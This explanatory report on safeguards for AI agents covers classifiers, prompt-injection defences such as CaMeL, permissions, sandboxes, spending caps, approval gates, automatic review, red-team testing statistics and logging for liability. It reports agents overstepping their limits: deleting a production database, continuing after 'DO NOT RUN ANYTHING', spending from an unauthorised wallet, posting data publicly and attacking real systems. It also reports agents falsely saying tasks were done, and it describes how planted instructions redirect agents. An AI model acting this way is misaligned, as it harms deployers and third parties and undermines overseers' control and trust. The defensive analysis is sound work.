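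Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate by running it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in "shadow" mode, which records what the system would have refused. It flagged about 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the fall. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist would probably be refused much more often than the average rate suggests.

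Anthropic trained these classifiers only for weapons, so they would not stop an employee from writing scam emails. OpenAI has built classifiers that also use a model's activations, but to detect cyber abuse. A developer relying on a classifier in court has to show that the classifier covered the kind of harm that occurred.

### Monitoring across conversations

A request may look ordinary on its own but suspicious alongside earlier ones, so developers also look for patterns across conversations, often after the conversations have ended. They can then restrict or suspend an account. OpenAI calls this part of its system "offline detection and threat disruption" and says it has also improved how its safeguards use context from earlier conversations.

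Monitoring after the event doesn't delay replies, but the company has to keep its customers' conversations and pay people to investigate suspicious ones, which raises privacy concerns. Mistakes at this layer can also do more harm than wrongly refusing a single request, because suspending an account by mistake could leave the office firm unable to pay its bills.

Monitoring may catch misuse too late. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025 had already broken into a few of their targets by the time Anthropic reported on them. A flag that nobody acts on can also count against the company in court, as an ignored test report can.

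### Why prompt injection needs a different defence

Classifiers for dangerous content don't help much against prompt injection, because the planted instruction may be ordinary. "Send the March invoices to this address" is a normal request from an employee but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. A defence therefore has to track where each instruction and piece of data came from.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this with software outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose an employee tells the office agent to pay the invoice that a paper supplier has just emailed. With CaMeL, the agent would proceed roughly as follows.

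1. A "privileged" language model receives the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a plan: open the email, find the amount and the account number, then make the payment. It never sees the invoice, so text in the invoice can't change the plan.
2. A "quarantined" language model reads the invoice and extracts the amount and account number. It has no tools, so even if hidden text takes control of it, it cannot pay anyone or send anything.
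3. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan and keeps a label on every value showing its source. It marks the account number as coming from an outsider's email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's security policies. If the firm allows payments only to accounts in its own supplier records, the interpreter blocks a payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice.

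The last two steps matter because a harmless plan can contain harmful data. A fraudster who can't add a new payment may still be able to redirect an expected one.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in what they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. These results are better evidence than a high refusal rate, because the protection comes from the design and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

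The design rules out some useful tasks. An employee might reasonably tell the agent to read the landlord's email and do whatever the landlord asks. Under CaMeL, the privileged model has to plan without reading the email, so it can't turn the landlord's requests into new steps. The same problem affects any task in which the agent has to choose its next step based on what it finds. Somebody also has to write the security policies, and strict ones will block legitimate payments, such as the first payment to a new supplier, until a person approves them.

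CaMeL also can't verify that the data is true. If the fraudster's invoice overstates the amount and the policies don't cover amounts, the firm will overpay a genuine supplier.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that assign each other tasks. Outside text can't enter the instructions that one agent passes to another, so the user's request and other trusted information still fix the overall plan. But outside text can influence which branch of the plan the agents follow. Suppose the plan is to pay overdue invoices today and hold the rest until Friday. A fraudster can get paid sooner by marking an invoice "overdue", though he can't add a step to the plan. The firm therefore has to make sure every branch is safe, including those it expects the agents to use rarely.

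### Robustness figures from 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The percentages look alike but measure different things.

| Model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Share of requests refused in jailbreak tests for forbidden cyber help | 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, October | Resistance to attempts to override higher-ranked instructions | 99.99% and 99.79% |
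| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, October | Resistance to instructions planted in outside material | 97.13% and 95.80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Share of planted instructions that succeeded | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Prompt injection success by the 200th attempt, on a system with a graphical interface and safeguards on | 57.1% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI and describes how often the model refused, so other layers might still catch some of the remaining 8.5%. The October results come from OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI used GPT-Red in these tests and also trained the models to resist it, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

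TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that users' direct attempts to override GPT-5.6 Sol's higher-ranked instructions succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than planted instructions did. The October results show the same gap, which is a concern for office agents that regularly read other people's emails. TechRepublic also noted that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

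Attack success rates for Claude varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, so these numbers don't describe its current models, but a deployer choosing a model should still look for results from the setting in which its agent will work.

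Newer models are not always more robust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic disclosed this decline, but the researchers thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A deployer that upgrades its agent's model without checking could therefore end up with weaker protection.

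### Models whose safeguards a user can remove

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through its safeguards, and the company can change them at any time. In 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, but Anthropic could protect every user of the model at once.

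A developer of an open-weight model can't enforce its safeguards after release. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer's account checks, classifiers and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover these copies. The refusal training comes with the weights, but a user with some technical skill can train it away. The developer won't see this happen and has no account to suspend. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

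Open-weight models do have advantages. A firm can run one without sending its clients' data to an outside company, and independent researchers can study the model closely. They can also run in the same agent software as other models, as in Shapira and colleagues' study, where four of the six agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

The choice of model changes who has to provide the safeguards. If the office firm runs an open-weight model itself, nobody else screens requests or watches for misuse, so the firm has to add those layers or go without. It would struggle to blame the developer for the lack of a classifier that the firm could have installed itself. But the firm cannot stop a criminal from downloading the same model and removing its refusals, and only the developer had a chance to prevent that, before it published the weights.

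Prompt injection is easier to deal with because the person running the model is usually a potential victim and so has no reason to remove the protection. A defence like CaMeL also works outside the model, so a firm can use it with either an open-weight model or one that a company serves.

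## Limiting what an agent may do

A payment cap in the office firm's accounting software still works when a fraudster's email has led the agent's model to classify a large payment as urgent and authorised. The software rejects any payment above the cap, and the email has no effect on that check.

This protection fails if the agent can change the limit. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so they could change any rule written there. The software enforcing the limit also needs to get its facts from a source other than the model. A rule that allows only "approved purchases" doesn't restrict the agent if the model itself marks purchases as approved.

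OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023) recommended such limits when most agents were still experiments. Its seven practices included restricting an agent's actions, requiring a person's approval for important ones, having a second AI system monitor the first, and keeping a way to turn the agent off. Companies have since built all of these into products, but human approval has turned out to be less reliable than it sounds.

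### Permissions and credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, to use other software. A deployer can often restrict a credential to one project, to certain operations (reading but not deleting, for example) or to a short period. If a token expires after an hour, someone who finds it a month later can't use it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 when a coding agent used a token with far too many permissions. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor and doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did this with a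 single command, using the token, which it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups appeared to have gone too.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories and calendars. Railway later recovered all the data.

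Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". These tokens mostly restrict where a token works, such as a single project or environment. If managing domains required access to production, one of them might still have allowed the deletion, because it would not have been limited to changing domains.

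Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. But the model wrote that list after Crane asked for an explanation, so the list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

Narrow permissions take work, because someone has to figure out what each job requires and fix the agent's access when it gets stuck. They usually fail because a busy person picks the broadest access token and forgets about it. Short expiry times help with forgotten tokens, but they don't stop an agent from misusing a token that is still valid.

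### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses one by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in the sandbox can usually write only to the current project folder and have no network access. Codex's settings folder is read-only even inside that project, so the agent can't loosen its own limits. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026) describes how macOS, Linux and Windows enforce the file and network limits that the user chooses.

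A deployer can turn off an agent's network access, limit it to listed sites, or leave it open. Turning it off blocks a lot of harm. An agent that reads a hidden instruction to send client files to an outsider then cannot send them, and the PocketOS delete command would not have reached Railway. The cloud version of Codex also removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work, so there are fewer to find.

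Programmers constantly need the network to install packages or look things up, and people who tire of network restrictions tend to remove them altogether. Data can also leak through a permitted site. In one incident at Anthropic, an attempt to upload a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Many companies allow such sites because their programmers use them every day.

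Sandboxes do much less for an agent that sends email or pays bills, since its whole job is to affect systems outside the sandbox.

### Lists of allowed actions

A deployer can list the actions an agent may take (an allowlist) or the actions it may not take. An allowlist is safer because it blocks any action the deployer didn't anticipate. Some of those actions are useful, so people add entries until the agent no longer runs into blocked actions.

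One careless entry can make a whole list of allowed commands ineffective. A permission that looks modest, such as running Python programs, can let an agent delete files, read passwords and contact other computers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic found similar rules among users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

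A list of what an agent may do can also be too short. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' study had no tool for deleting an email that someone wanted kept secret. It disabled its whole email client instead, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. It could do this because the researchers had given it unrestricted access to the computer's command line. An agent with a "delete this message" tool and no command line would have been safer and more useful.

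### Spending and rate caps

Spending caps limit how much an agent can pay in one transaction, to one recipient or in one day. Rate caps limit how often it can act. This helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up computing time, a problem Shapira and colleagues also observed.

Caps limit the losses from mistakes, though they don't prevent the mistakes themselves. With a cap of $5,000 a day, an agent that goes wrong for three days before anyone notices can lose at most $15,000. The deployer therefore has to consider how quickly somebody would notice a problem as well as how large the cap should be.

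A spending cap limits only the accounts it applies to. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and failed to get free tokens to test it. The model then used a funded wallet without permission to pay the fees. The tokens had little real value, but a cap on the model's own budget would not have prevented this, because the model spent somebody else's money. Caps should apply to the accounts that hold the funds, and the agent should not have access to other accounts.

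A fraudster can also get around a cap by splitting one large invoice into several that each fall just below it. A cap on the total paid to each supplier helps prevent this. But all these caps will sometimes make the agent reject a genuine bill, possibly an urgent one.

Deployers have to set the spending limits themselves. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that a 40-member industry body governed the standard that agents use to spend money, and that the US government had issued no rules of its own.

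### Previews and reversible operations

A preview shows what an action would do before it takes effect. Railway, for example, can collect a set of changes and show the differences for a person to check. An undo period lets people reverse an action afterwards.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours after someone deleted it through the website, but deletions through its API, the interface that software agents and other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to the API. This delay was the second limit missing at PocketOS, and in some ways the more valuable one, because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed that the token was too powerful.

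Undo periods take up storage, and they can delay erasure when a client has asked a company to erase data promptly. Some actions can't be undone. Once the office agent has emailed a client's address to a violent former husband, deleting the sent message doesn't help. Money is difficult to recover once paid, but a company can easily delay a payment until the next working day.

### Which actions need approval

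A confirmation gate is useful where permissions and caps can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require approval for any action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties. That would include deleting a database, paying a large invoice, accepting a contract or publishing an accusation against somebody.

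The last category, actions that affect third parties, needs some judgement. Almost every email affects a third party, and an agent that asked for approval to send each one would save no time. A deployer could let the agent send routine messages to existing contacts and hold all others for approval.

Heyneman's Davos agent shows that it can be hard to require approval at the right step. Nothing required the agent to get his approval before it accepted the 24,000-franc sponsorship. But the agent made that commitment by negotiating in messages, and to the software an acceptance looks much like a polite enquiry. Yao notes that technical risks, such as running a command, trigger the approval gates in coding agents, but a legally important step may not.

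A deployer could address this by holding every message that discusses money, or by using a classifier to detect commitments. It could also have each message state that only the user can agree to terms. This statement wouldn't prevent a dispute, but it would make it harder for the other side to argue that it reasonably thought it had a deal.

The approval request should state the amount, the recipient and the source of the payment details. The software should take these from its own records rather than from the model's summary, because a model deceived by a fraud may describe the payment as legitimate. The deployer must also decide how long an approval lasts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a system in which users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option reduces the number of approval requests, but it can also permit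 many later commands that the user hasn't reviewed.

### What happens when people click through

People pay less attention to approval requests the more often an agent makes them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading.

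Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one permission prompt with one for an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

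These testers had no data of their own at risk, so people protecting a real database might be more careful. But the lack of risk does not easily explain the decline over a session. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users with broadly similar results. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

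People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands. Some users may just have disliked the plan, but the difference suggests that it is better to ask people to approve a few important decisions than hundreds of trivial ones.

A company that defends itself in a lawsuit by showing that employees had to approve the agent's actions can expect the plaintiff's lawyer to ask how many requests those employees approved on the day of the incident and how long they spent on each.

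### Stopping the agent

A deployer needs to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. Crane recounts that a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. Ending the process or revoking the agent's credentials is more reliable than telling the agent to stop.

Some agents also restart on their own. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study ran on OpenClaw, which by default prompts an agent to check for work every 30 minutes, even after the user closes the chat window. Several agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, so whoever stops an agent should check the bank account or database directly.

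People are often too slow to use a stop button, and nobody could have pressed one in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. Automatic stops can help. Claude Code's automatic approval system goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the process ends if there is no user to ask. An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and stopping halfway can cause problems, such as a payment that has gone out but doesn't appear in the accounts.

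### Automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex

Because people approve nearly everything, Anthropic and OpenAI now let users have another model review risky actions. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of permissions. Claude Code can read and search files without a check, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder, where programmers can review and reverse the changes. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

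The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision, and it doesn't receive web pages or files that might contain hidden instructions. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside site.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead, but the agent must request approval for anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same size. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox,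 and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven rejected actions, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

The two companies have published these error rates:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at launch | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| Claude Code, at launch | 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Missed 17% |
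| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Rejected 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases in which the agent overstepped | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections of three serious kinds | Missed 0.7% |

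The 17% figure comes from only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually identified the missed actions as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to them. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

An outside test gave a much worse result. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios with varying levels of risk, in which auto mode failed to block 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. For actions in the tier that the classifier reviews, the rate was 70.3%. The test used the older Sonnet 4.6 model, and its scenarios were probably harder than ordinary use. Still, a company that quoted only the 11% figure in court would be leaving out unfavorable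 evidence.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any approval system. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

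Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For other work, the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that a classifier is better than a tired reviewer, but it doesn't show that a classifier is better than a careful one.

### When a user switches approvals off

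Many people prefer to let agents act without review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or set Claude Code to run commands without approval.

Yao would treat a user's knowing switch to an autonomous mode as one piece of evidence about fault. If the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it could increase the user's share of the blame. It could also support a defence of assumption of risk, which limits or bars a claim by someone who knowingly accepted a danger. But Yao would not treat one setting as consent to everything the agent does. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies by itself has not agreed to let it make up defamatory claims about a stranger.

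The waiver also affects only the person who gave it. The car rental businesses that lost their bookings had no say in how PocketOS ran its coding agent, so a setting that someone at PocketOS chose could hardly count as their consent.

Developers try to make the choice to turn off checks an informed one by giving the settings names that warn users, such as "dangerously-skip-permissions" and "danger-full-access". But a developer that knows a quarter of sessions start without checks can't plausibly call this use unforeseeable. A plaintiff might argue that the developer should have kept a few limits in place even in those sessions, such as a block on deleting backups.

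A business can make the decision for its staff. Administrators can set the default mode for everyone in Claude Code and restrict who or what reviews requests in Codex. A business that leaves the choice to each employee will have trouble blaming the one who chose badly.

A user who never changed the settings has not waived anything. Auto mode is now the default, so Anthropic replaced that user's approval with a classifier. If the classifier allows a destructive command, Anthropic will probably find it harder to argue that the user should have caught it. Its best answer would be that most users would not have caught it either.

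### Loosening approval in stages

Approval can also depend on how well an agent has performed so far. Suppose a clinic starts using an AI system that issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample. The clinic could also restrict the system to a short list of topical treatments.

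The move from the first stage to the second is the most significant change, because a later review can't stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient and can only catch the mistake in time to correct it. That is more acceptable for a skin cream than for a blood thinner, and the short list limits the system to drugs like skin creams.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A system that makes a serious mistake in 3% of prescriptions would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). For 500 prescriptions, an error rate of about 0.6% would give the same 5% chance. A business that loosens approval in this way should decide in advance how many mistakes would return the agent to the first stage. It should also start again whenever it changes the model, because the old record belongs to a different system.

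### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the small firm replaces its office agent with one that only reads supplier emails and pays invoices. The firm receives about 80 invoices a month, mostly for less than $2,000, and staff record a purchase order whenever they buy something. A bookkeeper works on weekdays. The firm could set up the agent like this:

| Task | What the agent may do | Cap | Approval |
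|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails | Read the invoices mailbox and no other | 200 messages a day | None |
| Check an invoice | Read supplier records and purchase orders, but not edit them | None | None |
| Pay a supplier on file whose invoice matches an order | Schedule payment for the next working day | $2,000 per invoice, $4,000 per supplier per week, $10,000 per day overall | None |
| Pay a supplier on file when the invoice exceeds a cap or doesn't match an order | Prepare the payment | $25,000 per invoice | Bookkeeper, plus the owner above $10,000 |
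| Add a supplier or change bank details | Flag the request | Not applicable | Bookkeeper makes the change after phoning a number already on file |
| Reply to a supplier | Send one of three standard messages to the address on file | 20 messages a day | Bookkeeper writes anything else |
| Agree to prices or terms | Nothing | Not applicable | Owner handles this personally |

The accounting software enforces the payment rules, and the agent never has the bank password. Its credentials expire at the end of each working day. It can connect to the mail server and the accounting software but not to the rest of the internet. The bookkeeper or the owner can cancel its credentials and any scheduled payments at any time. If the software rejects three payments in one day, it pauses the agent.

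If a fraudster poses as the paper supplier and asks for payment to a new account, the agent can only flag the request. The bookkeeper then phones the supplier at the number on file, because a number in the email might reach the fraudster. If somebody splits a $9,000 bill into five invoices of $1,800, the first two may go through, but the third would go to the bookkeeper because it would exceed the supplier's weekly cap.

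These limits won't prevent every loss. A dishonest supplier could send a $1,900 invoice that matches a real order for goods it never delivered. The agent would pay it because its records don't show whether the goods arrived. The supplier could take up to $4,000 a week this way until somebody checked the storeroom.

The bookkeeper might have to approve ten payments a month, which is few enough to review carefully. For each, the software should show the supplier's name, the amount, the matching order if there is one, and the last few payments to the same supplier, so that an unusual amount stands out.

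## Testing the safeguards and keeping the record

The firm won't know whether the invoice agent's limits work until somebody tries to get past them. If a payment later goes to a fraudster, the firm may also have to show a court what it tested and what it found. That is much easier if the firm decided before the test what would count as a failure.

### Designing the test

The firm could test whether a stranger's email can make the agent pay an account that isn't in the firm's supplier records, since "the agent is secure" is too vague to test. The tester should check the accounting software for the payment, because agents sometimes report things that didn't happen.

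It helps to count attempted payments separately from completed ones. Suppose that in 300 attacks the model tries to make the forbidden payment 12 times, and the software rejects all 12. The firm then knows that its protection depends on the software, which matters if someone later proposes loosening the payment rules.

The tester should attack the whole agent, with the tools, permissions and standing instructions it will have in live use. A developer's figures for the model alone can't reveal a bug in the firm's payment rules. The test should use fake money and suppliers but the same software as the live system.

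The test itself has to be safe for outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Testers should therefore check the network connection directly rather than rely on the model to notice a mistake.

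People who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Independent testers are more likely to try other attacks, and they have less reason to stop while the results look good. They should know how the defence works and have time to change their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would. A small firm can't afford weeks of such testing, but it could ask its supplier for independent results and spend a day attacking its own payment rules.

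The firm also needs to test the agent on genuine invoices, since an agent that refused every payment would get a perfect score on the fraud tests. If the agent wrongly held 2% of genuine invoices, the bookkeeper would have one or two extra to check each month. At 20% she would have 16 and might start approving them without looking.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the tester makes 300 attacks and none succeeds. This doesn't justify reporting a success rate of zero, because a clean test has the same weakness as the clinic's clean record. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above about 1%.

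Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After *n* independent attempts with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To derive it, call the true rate *p* and find the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

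An attacker can make up for a 1% success rate by trying repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The invoice agent may read 200 messages a day, so a fraudster could make all those attempts within a day.

| Attacks in the test, none successful | Highest true rate the test can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
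|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | almost 100% |
| 300 | about 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 2% |

These calculations apply to safeguards whose results vary from one attempt to the next, such as a model's tendency to refuse. A $2,000 payment cap works the same way every time, so a tester learns more by trying $1,999, $2,000 and $2,001 than by trying 300 random amounts. A small firm can test a fixed rule thoroughly in an afternoon, which is another reason to rely on action guardrails for the worst harms.

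### Attackers who learn from failure

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success regardless of how the others turned out. A fraudster who adapts breaks this assumption. If the agent ignores a fake change of bank details, the fraudster might next try a fake credit note, and then an invoice that copies the wording of one the firm has already paid. The chance of success may rise with each attempt. Once an attack works, the fraudster can repeat it or sell it to others, and it may then work nearly every time.

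Test attacks can also be too similar to each other. Three hundred rewordings of "ignore your previous instructions" are closer to one attempt than to 300, because a model that resists one version will probably resist the rest. Applying the rule of three to them would make the agent look far safer than the test showed.

In the graphical-interface tests without safeguards, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of the first 30 would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attempts were far from independent. The most likely explanation is that some test scenarios were much harder than others. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks on which the agent is very easy to fool.

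A defensible test report would record how many different methods the testers tried, how long they spent, what they knew about the defence and how well their best attack worked. The firm can then claim that its agent withstood those attacks, which is a narrower claim than saying that 99% of all attacks will fail.

The result also applies only to the version tested, so the firm should test again after every change of model or permissions. If the bookkeeper starts letting the agent write its own emails to suppliers, the old test won't show whether a supplier can talk it into accepting a price rise. Repeating old attacks will show whether a known weakness has come back, but the tester also needs new attacks because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

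### Which records to keep

Yao would make the log of the user's interaction with the agent the main evidence in a lawsuit. People's intentions are hard to prove from a vague instruction, and researchers can't yet explain a neural network's behaviour from its internals well enough for a court. A log can show where the agent departed from the task its user authorised. In Heyneman's case, for example, it could show whether the agent asked him about the sponsorship before accepting it.

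For the invoice agent, the firm should keep at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything the model received, including standing instructions and emails | Whether a bad instruction came from an employee or a stranger |
| Tool calls | Each request, its time and its result | What the agent did |
| Approvals | What the screen showed, who approved it and how quickly | Whether the bookkeeper reviewed the payment |
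| Permissions | The limits in force and every change to them | Whether somebody had raised a cap |
| Test results | The version, the attacks, the failures and the work wrongly blocked | Whether the firm knew about the weakness |
| Release decisions | Who approved the agent, which risks they accepted and why | Whether anyone considered a safer option |
| Incident reports | When the incident happened, when the firm found it and whom it told | Whether the firm responded promptly |

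Ordinary software should write the log while the agent works and store it where the agent can't edit it. An explanation the model writes afterwards, like the "confession" Crane published after PocketOS lost its database, can't replace the log. The log will contain bank details and private emails, so the firm should restrict who can read it and delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A company with no documents from before the incident would have to rely on its employees' memories to rebut those conclusions.

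### When the logs are missing

The plaintiff normally has to prove carelessness, so a missing log can help a defendant. But it hurts a company that wants to blame a jailbreak and can't show that one took place. A missing log would hurt more if courts adopted the "malfunction doctrine" that Ramakrishnan proposes. The plaintiff could then get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. A developer without records would have little to offer the jury in its defense.

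A court may also infer that missing records would have hurt the party that lost them, which is called an adverse inference. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for this inference when the lost records are electronic.

Suppose the firm automatically deletes its logs after 30 days. Ten days after a disputed payment, a supplier's lawyer threatens to sue, but nobody turns off the deletion. The firm had a duty to preserve the logs once it could reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the logs are lost because the firm did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair any harm to the supplier's case, such as letting the supplier present evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the firm only after finding that the firm intended to deprive the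 supplier of them.

State courts have their own rules, and New York's can allow an adverse inference even when evidence was lost through mere negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

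Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a firm that never kept logs, since it lost nothing. But the supplier could argue that letting an agent pay bills without a log was itself careless, and a jury might well agree.

### Finding incidents and reporting them

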